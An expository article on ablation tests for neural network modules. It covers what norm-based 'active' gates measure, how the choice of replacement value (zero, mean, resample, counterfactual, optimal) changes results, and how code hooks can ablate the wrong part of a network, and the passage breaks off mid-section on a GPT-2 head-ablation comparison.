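# Ablation tests for whether a neural module is active, and how they mislead

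## What an ablation test is and what it can show

In an ablation test, an experimenter removes or freezes one part of a trained neural network, runs the network again on the same input, and measures what changes. The part under test, called the module, may be a layer, a block of layers, a single attention head or a small added sub-network. Researchers use these tests to find out which parts of a network produce a given behaviour, which parts they could delete to save computation, and whether a component they have added does anything.

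The simplest ablation test uses two runs. In the first, the experimenter leaves the network alone and records its internal state at some point after the module. In the second, the experimenter sets the module's output to zero and records the state at the same point. If the two records differ by more than a threshold, say 10 percent, the module counts as active. This kind of pass-or-fail rule is called a gate. It takes little compute, needs no labelled data and returns a single number. However, "active" can mean at least five different things, and this gate can test for only two of them.

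### Activations, norms and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps, each of which produces a list of numbers, or vector. The vector that a part of the network produces on a given input is called an activation. Activations change with the input, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. The norm of a vector v, written ‖v‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has norm 5.

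Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, organise their activations around a residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer l of such a model as

z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z is the stream, a is the output of the attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and m is the output of a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. Since everything enters the stream by addition, zeroing a module is easy. The procedure in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a multiplier of 1 or 0 on each component's output just before it joins the stream, and touches no learned weight. Every later layer then works from the altered stream, so the module's influence on those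 layers disappears along with its own contribution. Zero is only one of several possible replacements, and an arbitrary one from the network's point of view, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out.

One more ingredient matters. Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale the stream before other parts read it. RMSNorm, the kind in McGrath and colleagues' model, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries:

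RMSNorm(z) = (z / σ(z)) · G, with σ(z) = √((z₁² + … + z_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of entries, and G holds one learned scaling factor for each. Because of the division, if one entry grows, all the others come out smaller.

### A toy network

The later arguments use a network small enough to check by hand. Its residual stream holds two numbers, which are (40, 0) before module A runs. Module A adds (0, 3), making the stream (40, 3). The output is the second number, so the intact network outputs 3.

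Zeroing module A leaves the stream at (40, 0), and the output drops from 3 to 0. Everything the network did on this input came from A. The usual measure for a gate is the relative change, the norm of the difference between the intact and the ablated activation divided by the norm of the intact one:

‖(40, 3) − (40, 0)‖ / ‖(40, 3)‖ = 3 / 40.1 ≈ 0.075

The change is 7.5 percent, so the module fails a gate set at 10 percent. If the stream also received (6, 0) from another module, removing that module would change the stream by 6 / 46.1, or 13 percent. It would pass the gate, even though the output is 3 with or without it.

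This example deliberately puts the large number in an entry that the output does not use. With an RMSNorm before the output (and scaling factors of 1), the intact network's output would be 0.106. Raising the first number from 40 to 80 would reduce the output to 0.053, even though the second number would still be 3. A module can therefore affect the output without writing to the entry that the output uses. The toy network has no normalisation layer unless the point being made requires one.

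### From brain lesions to single units

Before neural networks existed, neuroscientists were already damaging or chemically silencing regions of the brain to see which abilities suffered. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such experiments could show that face-selective neurons take part in recognising faces, but left open what those neurons compute. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), the computer scientist Allen Newell brought the term "ablation" to technical systems, to describe a way of learning what each component of a complex system contributes.

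Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) applied ablation to modern networks in an influential paper, *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They tested three image classifiers, the largest a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. A "single direction" is the activation of one unit, or a weighted combination of the activations of several. They set more and more units to zero and measured how accuracy fell. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost their accuracy after far fewer units were set to zero than networks trained on true labels did.

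They also ranked units by class selectivity, which is how strongly a unit responds to one class of image over the rest. Neuroscientists and network researchers had paid most attention to highly selective units. But selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage from ablation, and removing a highly selective unit could make almost no difference. The correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in the smallest network and −0.428 in a mid-sized one.

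Work on transformers followed a similar course. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how researchers first treated attention weights, which record how strongly a head draws on each word, as an explanation of what a model was doing. Others then showed that drastically changing those weights could leave the predictions unchanged. Researchers came to treat removal experiments as stronger evidence. In an early set of these experiments on the 144 heads of the language model BERT, most heads contributed very little.

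### Five claims in the word "active"

When someone reports that a module is active, the report may mean any of the following:

1. The module's output is not zero.
2. The module changes later activations.
3. Removing the module changes behaviour more than any disturbance of that size would.
4. The behaviour needs the module.
5. The behaviour uses the module's input-dependent content, the part of its output that varies with the input.

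Claim 1 can be checked from the module's output, without any intervention. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, one rule counts a unit as alive if its average output over a set of game screens is above 0.01. The researchers thought this count would mean little unless the agent used the units, so they tested claim 4 by silencing units in a trained agent and letting it play again. Their criterion was that the score should fall to a low level, fixed in advance, when they silenced the live units, and should stay about the same when they silenced the dead ones.

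The norm gate measures claim 2. When the replacement is zero, a gate immediately after the module adds little to claim 1, because the difference between the intact and ablated streams at that point is exactly the module's output. The gate therefore measures the size of the output again, but as a share of the stream. Further downstream, the change also depends on how later layers respond to the missing output.

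Researchers sometimes interpret such measures as evidence that a module is necessary. In *AG-REPA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate audio by predicting, at each step, a vector that moves a noisy signal towards a finished sound. They switched off one layer at a time, measured the relative change in the predicted vector, and described the result as quantifying the layer's "causal necessity". In one configuration, the first layer scored 0.167 on speech and the next highest scored 0.07. These scores measure how much the prediction changed, and a large change need not make the audio worse. When Zhang and colleagues used the score to choose which layers should receive extra supervision in training, the resulting speech was closer to real recordings than when they chose layers for the information they stored (a distance of 1.29 against 1.68, where lower is better).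 This suggests the score is useful for deciding where to add a training signal, but a layer can be a good place for one without being necessary to the finished model.

Passing the gate therefore supports claims 1 and 2, but failing it does not refute even these claims, because both are true of module A, which fails at 10 percent.

The norm doesn't help with claim 3, as the toy network shows. Zeroing A adds (0, −3) to the stream. Swapping the two entries and adding (−3, 0) instead changes the stream to (37, 3). The relative change is again 7.5 percent, but the output is still 3, so only the real ablation removes the behaviour. The swapped version is a size-matched null, a perturbation with the same norm and point of entry as the real ablation but no relation to what the module computed. The content effect is the damage from the real ablation minus the damage from the null, here 3 − 0 = 3.

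Real networks do not always give such clear results. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ran this comparison on image classifiers with 50,000 photographs. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and a shuffled perturbation of equal size reduced it by almost exactly as much. The average content effect was between −0.044 and +0.016 points. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their nulls, so the comparison can find content effects where they exist. Nobody tries every disturbance of a given size, so in practice the "any" in claim 3 covers only a sample. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets a related standard for attention heads: removing a head should have a larger effect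 than removing matched control heads, on data held back from the original selection.

Claim 4 calls for a measure of behaviour, such as accuracy or the probability of the right answer, rather than a measure of activations. Module A satisfies the claim. A module whose removal leaves behaviour unchanged is harder to interpret. Kadem and Zheng note that if two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect. Removing one module without changing behaviour therefore shows that the network does not need it, but not that it was idle in the intact network. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) similarly concludes that, for redundant codes, a null result from ablation is not by itself a reason to call a component unimportant.

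Neither claim 4 nor claim 5 implies the other. If module A adds (0, 3) on every input, the output needs that contribution, but it carries no information about the input, so a constant could replace it. One run on one input can't show whether A's contribution is constant or varies with the input. The reverse also occurs. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built small language models whose modules exchange messages through a shared channel. In a variant with a second route between the modules, zeroing the channel made it look nearly unnecessary, but swapping in a message from another input showed that the model was still using the channel.

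An intervention such as ablation can establish that a component matters, but even a large drop in accuracy can fit several accounts of what the component does. Hu and colleagues call this the gap between causal relevance and causal role. He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their training data. In one, the receiving module only passed on another module's answer, while in the other it combined the other module's message with facts of its own. Accuracy and ablation gave the same result for both models.

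### Direct and total effect

A module can influence the output along two kinds of path. Its contribution may travel straight down the residual stream to the output, or later layers may read it and change what they write. McGrath and colleagues separate the two with definitions from the theory of causal inference. Let u be the input, Y the output of interest, Z the module's output and z′ its replacement. Let M stand for all the other activations, with m(u) their values in the intact run. Then

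total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

"Do" means that the experimenter imposes the value. The total effect includes any reaction of later parts to the change. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter holds those parts at the values they have without the change.

In the toy network nothing comes after A, so both effects equal −3. If a later module reads the second number and adds the same amount again, the intact output is 6. Zeroing A then reduces the output to 0, so the total effect is −6. If the later module is held at its original contribution of 3, zeroing A reduces the output only to 3, so the direct effect is −3. The total effect can also be smaller in size than the direct effect. If the later module instead supplied a 3 whenever the second number fell to zero, the total effect would be 0 and the direct effect would still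 be −3.

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. McGrath and colleagues compared this with an estimate of the direct effect for each layer of their language model, on 1,209 prompts that required factual recall. To estimate the direct effect, they passed a layer's output alone through the last step of the network, which turns the stream into a score for each possible next word, and held the final normalisation factor σ at its value in the intact network. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect because later layers changed their output in ways that partly made up for the loss, a response known as self-repair. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the effects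 of the last layers were almost entirely direct.

A norm gate on a later activation also measures a total effect, but on that activation instead of on the output. The measurement includes the responses of the layers in between, so a small change may mean that the module wrote little or that those layers offset what it wrote.

### Removing a part and training without it

Engineers also say "ablation" when they build a network without some part, train it from scratch, and compare it with the full version. This can give very different numbers from removing the part after training. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) uses "ablation" only for removal from a trained network and calls the other procedure retraining.

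Tian's networks label every position along a genetic sequence, and some of their blocks let each position draw on more distant ones. Deleting those blocks from a trained network lowered its accuracy on simulated genomes by 0.351, while training networks without the blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.042, about an eighth as much. On real human data the ratio was 16 to 1. The gap arose because normalisation layers inside the blocks averaged along the whole sequence, which gave each position a summary of the entire input. Deleting the blocks removed part of that summary, and the remaining weights could not make up for it. A network trained without the blocks got the summary from its remaining normalisation layers. Tian checked this explanation by changing only what the normalisation averaged over. The two drops in accuracy differed by a factor of 9.1 to 9.8 when it averaged along the sequence,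 but only 1.1 to 1.3 when it did not.

Both figures are valid. The first measures what this trained network loses when someone removes the blocks, and the second is closer to how much a designer would gain by including them. Hu and colleagues describe a similar difference in zebra finches, where suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it.

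A component can also matter more during training than it does afterwards. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) studied the signals that tell a transformer where each word is in the text. Models trained without these signals from the start did consistently worse. But a model trained with them for 14,000 steps and then without them for 2,000 more did as well as one that kept them throughout. Because of those last 2,000 steps, the experiment combines ablation with training without the component. Even so, the signals mattered a great deal while the model was learning and hardly at all afterwards, and a test on the finished network alone could not have shown their importance during training.

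## Choosing what replaces the module's output

An ablation must replace the module's output with something, so its result depends on the replacement as well as the real output. Experimenters mostly use one of six replacements: zeros, the module's mean output, a separate mean for each position, the output on a random other input, the output on a closely matched input, or a constant trained to do as little harm as possible.

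A small change to the toy network shows how the replacements differ. Suppose module A, instead of always adding (0, 3), adds (0, 4) on half of all inputs, the "high" ones, and (0, 2) on the other half, the "low" ones. The rest of the stream is still (40, 0), so the network outputs 4 for high inputs and 2 for low ones. A's average contribution is still (0, 3).

### Six replacements

Zero ablation removes both the constant part of the module's output and the part that varies with the input. The toy network then outputs 0 on every input. This shows how the network performs with nothing in the module's place, but not whether a drop in performance comes from losing the constant 3 or the difference between 4 and 2.

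Mean ablation replaces the module's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. In a model that processes sequences, such as words or image patches, the average usually runs over positions as well. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes the variation. The toy network then outputs 3 for every input, which is right on average but no longer separates high inputs from low ones. Mean ablation is therefore useful for testing whether the network needs the part of the module's output that varies.

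Some of that variation may have nothing to do with the input's content. An attention head might write one vector at the start of every text and another further on, whatever the words are. A position-wise mean preserves this pattern by averaging each position separately. If module A added 4 at even positions and 2 at odd ones, a position-wise mean would change nothing, while an ordinary mean would erase the pattern. The position-wise mean therefore shows whether the network needs the module to respond to the input's content, as opposed to the position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* handles prompts of different lengths by averaging each position over all reference prompts long enough to include it, and using the average over all positions for any position beyond the longest prompt.

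Resample ablation replaces the module's output with its output on another input, drawn at random. The replacement is a vector that the module produces, but it carries information about the wrong input. In the toy network, A contributes 4 or 2 at random, so the network's output is wrong half the time. This shows whether it matters that the module's output comes from the current input.

Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from a second input that differs from the first in only one respect. In a widely used example, the language model GPT-2-small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". The second input is the same sentence with other names. Swapping in a module's output from that sentence removes the module's information about the names but keeps its information about grammar and word order, so the ablation tests only whether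 the module carries information about the names. In the toy network, pairing each high input with a low one makes the output wrong every time. The same swap is a transplant when the aim is to see whether behaviour follows the new content.

Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes the sixth method, optimal ablation. This method replaces the module's output with the one constant vector that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible, on average, to the intact model's on a chosen task. No formula gives this vector for a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks, while keeping the model's weights fixed. In the toy network, with squared error as the measure of closeness, the best constant is the mean. In a real network, the best constant can differ from the mean because later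 layers respond unevenly to different values. Optimal ablation shows how well the rest of the network could do if the module supplied no information about the input.

### How large a change each replacement makes

A norm gate responds to the size of the change, which depends on the replacement in a way we can predict with simple algebra. Let a be the module's output, μ its mean over the inputs and S its covariance matrix. The trace of S, tr S, is the sum of the variances of the output's entries, or the output's total variance. On a given input, a = μ + e, where e is the deviation from the mean. Over the inputs, e averages zero and ‖e‖² averages tr S.

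The perturbation δ is the replacement minus a. With zero as the replacement, δ = −(μ + e), and so

E‖δ‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·E[e] + E‖e‖² = ‖μ‖² + tr S

where E stands for the average over inputs. With the mean as the replacement, δ = −e, and the average squared size is tr S. With resampling, the replacement is μ + e′, where e′ comes from an independent input. Then δ = e′ − e. The product of e and e′ averages zero, which leaves 2 tr S.

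In the toy network, ‖μ‖² = 9 and tr S = 1. The root-mean-square change is therefore √10 ≈ 3.2 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and √2 ≈ 1.4 for resampling. The stream's norm is about 40.1, so these changes are 7.9, 2.5 and 3.5 percent of it. With a gate at 5 percent, module A counts as active under zero ablation and inactive under the other two. Yet mean ablation, which makes the smallest change, removes all the information the output carried about the input.

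The same algebra covers the remaining methods:

| Replacement | Average squared size | Typical size in the toy network | Output on high / low inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ‖μ‖² + tr S | 3.2 | 0 / 0 |
| Mean | tr S | 1 | 3 / 3 |
| Position-wise mean | average variance within a position | 1 | 3 / 3 |
| Resample | 2 tr S | 1.4 | 4 or 2 at random |
| Counterfactual | 2 tr S − 2 tr Cov(a, a′) | 2 | 2 / 4 |
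| Optimal constant c | ‖c − μ‖² + tr S | 1 | 3 / 3 |

In the counterfactual formula, a′ is the module's output on the second input. The formula assumes that the second inputs follow the same distribution as the first. Matched inputs usually produce similar outputs, which makes the covariance positive and the perturbation smaller than under resampling. The toy network is an exception because its pairs always differ. The last row shows that no constant makes a smaller perturbation than the mean. Optimal ablation can therefore move the stream further than mean ablation while doing less damage.

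Results from a real network fit the factor of two between resampling and mean ablation. In the smallest MambaVision model, Kousar and Zia found that resampling reduced accuracy significantly more than mean ablation did for seven of 12 blocks, and significantly less for none. The average difference was 0.18 percentage points. The two methods still ranked the blocks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

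### Missing information and false information

A replacement can hurt a network in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the module carried about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one or may form combinations with the rest of the stream that never occurred in training. When resampling puts a 4 on a low input, the later layers lose the right signal and receive a wrong one.

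Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all qualify. Counterfactual ablation does not, because the replacement comes from a second input that the experimenter builds from the first, so it may still carry useful information about the first. Among total ablations, the optimal constant always does the least damage. A random replacement does the average of the damage that each of its possible values would do as a constant, and the best constant can't do more than that average.

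Li and Janson argue that if two replacements both carry no information about the input, any extra damage from the worse one must be spoofing. They measured the damage from replacing the output of each attention head and feed-forward block in GPT-2-small on the sentences about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 percent as much damage as zeroing, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as using the mean. By their argument, most of the damage that the other three methods measured for a typical component was spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked the components much as counterfactual ablation did (a rank correlation of 0.907), while zeroing agreed far less with counterfactual ablation (0.590).

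The argument holds if the question is about information, but it fits less well if the question is whether the network needs the module at all. The original module A's output never varied, so replacing that output with the optimal constant does no damage. Li and Janson's accounting would therefore attribute the whole loss under zeroing to spoofing, even though the network depends on the 3 that A adds. Their method also needs a separate training run for each module and task, so it is poorly suited to a quick gate.

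### Is zero a fair replacement?

The usual objection to zeroing is that it pushes the network out of distribution, into states unlike any that occurred in training. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoid it because zero lies outside the range of natural activations, so accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to what the neurons do. In the toy example, any layers after module A would have been trained only with values between 2 and 4, so an input of 0 would be new to them.

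A large drop in performance after zeroing a module's output is hard to interpret. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed about five to ten attention heads in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had selected the heads for their role in answering trivia questions. The model's scores on four mathematics and science tests, which had ranged from 18.6 to 66.2, all fell to 0. When they did the same to a model with 7 billion parameters, two of the four scores rose and the other two fell by less than three points. The smaller model may have relied on those heads for every kind of task, or the zeros may have disturbed later layers so badly that it stopped producing usable answers. Repeating the test with mean ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

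An unnatural state can also produce a result that looks like a success. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive. The network labels an input as class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero. The third unit stays at zero on every natural input. For inputs of class B, they then added the average difference between the two classes, and the label changed to A as expected. For one of the two class B inputs, however, the change came entirely from the third unit switching on. The result appeared to confirm how the network recognises class A, but it depended on a mechanism that natural inputs never activate.

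The other replacements are open to the same objection. A mean can be unlike any of the vectors that went into it. In that small network, the average of the two natural class A vectors scores exactly 0, so the network does not label it as class A. Resampling avoids this because the module did produce the replacement, but the combination with the rest of the stream may still be new. Grant and colleagues give a geometric proof for a related case, showing that mixing coordinates from different natural vectors can produce unnatural ones unless the natural vectors fill a box aligned with the axes. For example, if all natural vectors lie within a circle of radius r centred on (0, 0), taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41r from its centre.

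Some unnatural vectors are harmless. If the next layer's weights multiply a change by zero, as the toy network's weights do for changes to its first number, the change cannot affect anything that layer computes. Grant and colleagues also describe a harmful case, in which an intervention gives the expected label in some contexts and an unrelated third label in others. They recommend that experimenters report how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and repeat the intervention in several contexts. Their measurements on larger models covered three kinds of intervention other than zeroing, but the worked examples apply to any artificial vector.

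Zeroing a module's output makes sense when the experimenter wants to know the effect of removing the module completely. An engineer who plans to delete a module without replacing it will run the network in the same state that zeroing creates. Even if that state is out of distribution, the damage is real and the engineer needs to know about it. Morcos and colleagues note that research on pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting units, generally uses zeros too. The case for zeroing is weaker if the engineer can put a constant in the module's place, since adding a fixed vector takes almost no compute and mean ablation then describes the plan better. The case is strongest for a module added to a finished network and trained while the original weights stayed frozen. Zeroing that module's output restores the original network, so the later layers again receive the kind of input they were trained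 on.

Zero can also be the more typical value. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on the feature maps of image classifiers, which are grids of values that each respond to one visual pattern. Setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting each element to its average over the training images, so they used zero in all their other experiments. They do not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that their units output zero whenever their input is negative. Such units often output zero, and one that is usually zero but occasionally large may rarely output its average. Whether zero is out of distribution depends on the module, and a histogram of its outputs is an easy way to check.

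### When the choice changes the finding

In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the choice of replacement reversed the conclusion. The experimenter had found a feature (a pattern of activation in the residual stream) that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one attention head in the same layer reduced the feature by 57 percent, which suggested that this head drove it. Replacing the head's output with its mean, called mean ablation, raised the feature by 7 percent. No head in the layer changed the feature by more than about 14 percent under mean ablation. By contrast, a second feature fell by about 30 percent under both methods when the experimenter ablated a different head.

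The out-of-distribution objection could explain the reversal. Another possible explanation is that the head contributed nearly the same vector on every prompt. All the prompts contained a repeated word, and the experimenter computed the mean over those same prompts. If the head's output barely varied, mean ablation would leave most of its contribution in place, while zeroing would remove it. The experimenter tested only one layer of one model and did not try resampling, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

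Han and colleagues made a larger comparison, covering 46 tasks in four areas. They used gradients to estimate which 0.1 percent of neurons mattered most for each task, then ablated the neurons chosen for one task while the model worked on another. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-32B when both tasks came from the same area.

| Area | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
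|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

All three methods caused a larger loss within an area than across areas, so the study's main finding does not depend on the choice of method, but the size of the loss does. Counterfactual ablation caused by far the largest loss because it supplies values from a problem with a different answer, which pushes the model towards a wrong one. Zeroing caused a larger loss than mean ablation in language and physical reasoning, and a smaller one in the other two areas. A test that required a loss of 7 points would pass only the formal-reasoning neurons under mean ablation, and only the language neurons under zeroing.

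Sometimes the methods agree closely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares zeros with position-wise means for whole circuits, which are sets of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that together support a task. Across five models and six tasks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97. On average, zeroing removed 56 percent of the intact accuracy and mean ablation removed 59 percent, after subtracting the loss from removing random components of the same number and type. Agreement was weaker for sets of individual neurons, where the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80 depending on how the researchers had selected them. Removing a large circuit may do so much damage that the replacement hardly matters. If so, this agreement is weak evidence that the choice is safe to ignore for a gate on one small module, where the effect is likely to be close to the threshold.

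### Freezing part of a computation

An experimenter can also leave a module running but fix one internal quantity that would normally change with the input. This tests a single mechanism inside the module, whereas ordinary ablation removes everything the module does. It also differs from freezing weights, which stops training from updating them.

Kousar and Zia used freezing to find out how much MambaVision depends on selection, the defining feature of the Mamba design. A Mamba layer reads the patches of an image in order and keeps a running summary, or state. Three quantities control the state. B determines what enters it from each patch, C determines what the layer reads out of it, and the step size Δ determines how quickly old contents fade. Selection means that Mamba computes these quantities from each patch, whereas earlier designs of this kind kept them constant.

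Kousar and Zia replaced the three quantities with averages over 256 reference images. In mean mode, they averaged over images and positions, which removed all variation. In position mode, they averaged over images only, so each position kept its own average and only the dependence on the image disappeared. After a complete freeze, the layer still works, but as a fixed filter that combines each patch with earlier ones in the same way for every image.

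Freezing all three quantities in all six Mamba layers at once lowered accuracy by 1.14 percentage points in mean mode, about one and a half times the sum of the losses from freezing each layer separately. No single-layer freeze lowered accuracy by more than 0.23 points, so those tests alone would suggest that the model barely uses selection. In position mode, the joint freeze lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. Ablating the six layers entirely lowered it by 3.90 points, so dependence on the image accounted for about 20 percent of their contribution (0.79 of 3.90 points). The share was 32 percent in the medium-sized model and 28 percent in the largest.

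Comparing the two modes also showed which quantities matter because they vary with the image. Freezing Δ alone in all six layers caused a drop of 0.54 points in mean mode but only 0.15 in position mode, so most of its effect came from a fixed pattern over positions. For B the drops were 0.27 points in mean mode and 0.25 in position mode, and for C they were 0.22 and 0.20. Keeping the position pattern hardly helped with B and C, so their contribution came mainly from varying with the image.

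A share of 20 to 32 percent could mean that the model needs little selection, or that freezing is a poor way to detect it. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a positive control, a case where selection has to matter. They gave mamba-130m, a small language model of the same design, sequences of 256 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Only a model that can pick out and recall earlier tokens can predict the second copy. The intact model's prediction error was 5.81 nats lower on the second copy than on the first (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Freezing B or C alone cut this advantage to less than 0.5 nats and copying accuracy from 19 percent to zero, while the error on the first copy barely changed. Freezing Δ in position mode left an advantage of 2.70 nats. The method therefore does detect selection where a task depends on it, and B and C again matter more than Δ.

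The effect of a freeze also depends on the measure. The joint freeze made MambaVision less accurate but more confident, raising its average confidence from 0.61 to 0.73 in mean mode. The average probability it gave to the correct class also rose, so an experimenter who looked only at that probability would conclude that selection made the model worse.

### The reference set

Every method that uses averages or other inputs needs a reference set, and the choice of set determines what the ablation treats as constant. If the reference set for module A contained only high inputs, its mean would be (0, 4). Mean ablation would change nothing on high inputs and turn every low input into a high one. A mean over general text removes much of what the module contributes to recognising a template, whereas a mean over prompts that all share the template preserves that contribution. The prompts with repeated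 words in the Gemma experiment may have had this effect.

Reference inputs can also overlap with the inputs used for scoring. Kousar and Zia took their 256 reference images from the 50,000 on which they measured accuracy. When they rescored 26 of their results on 48,000 images that were not used in any average, no effect changed by more than 0.024 points, so the overlap was harmless here.

A mismatch between the reference set and the test inputs did more harm. MambaVision normally receives images 224 pixels wide. Kousar and Zia also ran it at 384 pixels, with its attention layers adjusted to cover the larger image, and compared real ablations with size-matched nulls on 10,000 images. When they recomputed the means at 384 pixels, the real ablations lowered the score by 0.23 points more than the nulls did, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 0.33. When they reused the means from 224 pixels,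 the effect disappeared, with a difference of −0.005 points and an interval from −0.10 to 0.09.

The formula for a constant replacement shows how this can happen. If the experimenter uses an outdated mean c when the true mean is μ, the average squared perturbation grows from tr S to ‖c − μ‖² + tr S. The extra term comes only from the change of resolution, not from what the module computes on a particular image. A size-matched null includes the same extra disturbance, which makes the difference between the real perturbation and the null harder to see. A norm gate would have the opposite problem, because the larger perturbation could let a module pass only because its reference mean was out of date.

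## Checking that the intervention cuts only the intended module

Even a well-chosen replacement gives a misleading result if the code writes it to the wrong place. This mistake is easy to miss because the network usually keeps running and the test still returns a plausible number.

### How the code makes the cut

Most experimenters use a hook, a short function that the software calls while the network runs. A forward hook runs just after a chosen part of the network computes its output, and can overwrite that output before any later part uses it. A pre-hook runs just before the chosen part starts and can overwrite its input, and neither kind of hook changes the weights.

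*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, runs on two prompts together, one asking which city the Colosseum is in and the other asking about the Louvre. A hook on one early layer replaces an activation in the Louvre prompt with the activation at one position in the Colosseum prompt, and the model's answer for the Louvre changes from Paris to Rome. An ablation uses the same kind of hook but writes zeros, a mean or another neutral value.

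The hook must match the format in which the software returns activations. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a change in the Transformers software library that caused silent bugs in many experiments. Since version 4.54, the layers of Llama and Qwen models have returned their activations directly, rather than as the first item of a list. A hook that zeroes the first item used to ablate every prompt in the batch, but it would now ablate only the first prompt, so the average effect would be far too small.

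### Why a slice of the block's output is not a head

Each head in an attention block produces its own vector. The block joins these vectors end to end, multiplies the result by a weight matrix called the output projection, and adds the product to the residual stream. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses the fact that this product is a sum with one term per head:

block output = O₁W₁ + O₂W₂ + … + O_H W_H

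Here O_h is the vector from head h, and W_h is the part of the projection matrix that multiplies it. Setting O_h to zero removes one term and leaves the others unchanged. But each entry of the sum can contain a contribution from every head, so zeroing a slice of the block's output can remove part of every head's contribution.

When ablating one attention head, it is easy to zero 64 numbers after the output projection, which mixes the heads, instead of before it, because the sizes match. In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads produce 64 numbers each, or 768 in total, and the attention block also returns 768 numbers. Code that zeroes the first 64 therefore runs without error in either place.

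A version of the toy network shows the difference. Suppose module A, which adds (0, 3) to the stream, is an attention block with two heads that each produce one number. Head 1 produces 2, which the projection multiplies by (1, 1) to give (2, 2). Head 2 produces 1, which the projection multiplies by (−2, 1) to give (−2, 1). The sum is (0, 3).

| Intervention | Block adds | Stream | Network output |
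|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 3) | (40, 3) | 3 |
| Zero head 1 before the projection | (−2, 1) | (38, 1) | 1 |
| Zero head 2 before the projection | (2, 2) | (42, 2) | 2 |
| Zero the first number after the projection | (0, 3) | (40, 3) | 3 |
| Zero the second number after the projection | (0, 0) | (40, 0) | 0 |

Cutting before the projection shows that head 1 supplies 2 of the 3 units of output and head 2 supplies 1. An experimenter who cuts after the projection would wrongly conclude that head 2 supplies all of the output.

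The intervention should therefore be applied to the projection's input, using a pre-hook. Researchers differ on whether a head's "output" means its vector before or after the projection, but *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that zeroing the vector before the projection makes both zero.

Two details of newer models can still cause an ablation to affect heads other than the intended one. A head's width does not always equal the stream's width divided by the number of heads, so code that assumes it does may ablate parts of two heads. Many models also let several heads share the same keys and values, the vectors that a head uses to find and copy information from other positions. Changing a shared key or value affects every head that uses it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this problem by intervening on each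 head's own output just before the projection.

### How much the mistake changed the results for GPT-2

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang found the wrong version in an existing ablation program and compared it with the correct one on GPT-2 small. The model read four words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads by both methods and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct word fell.

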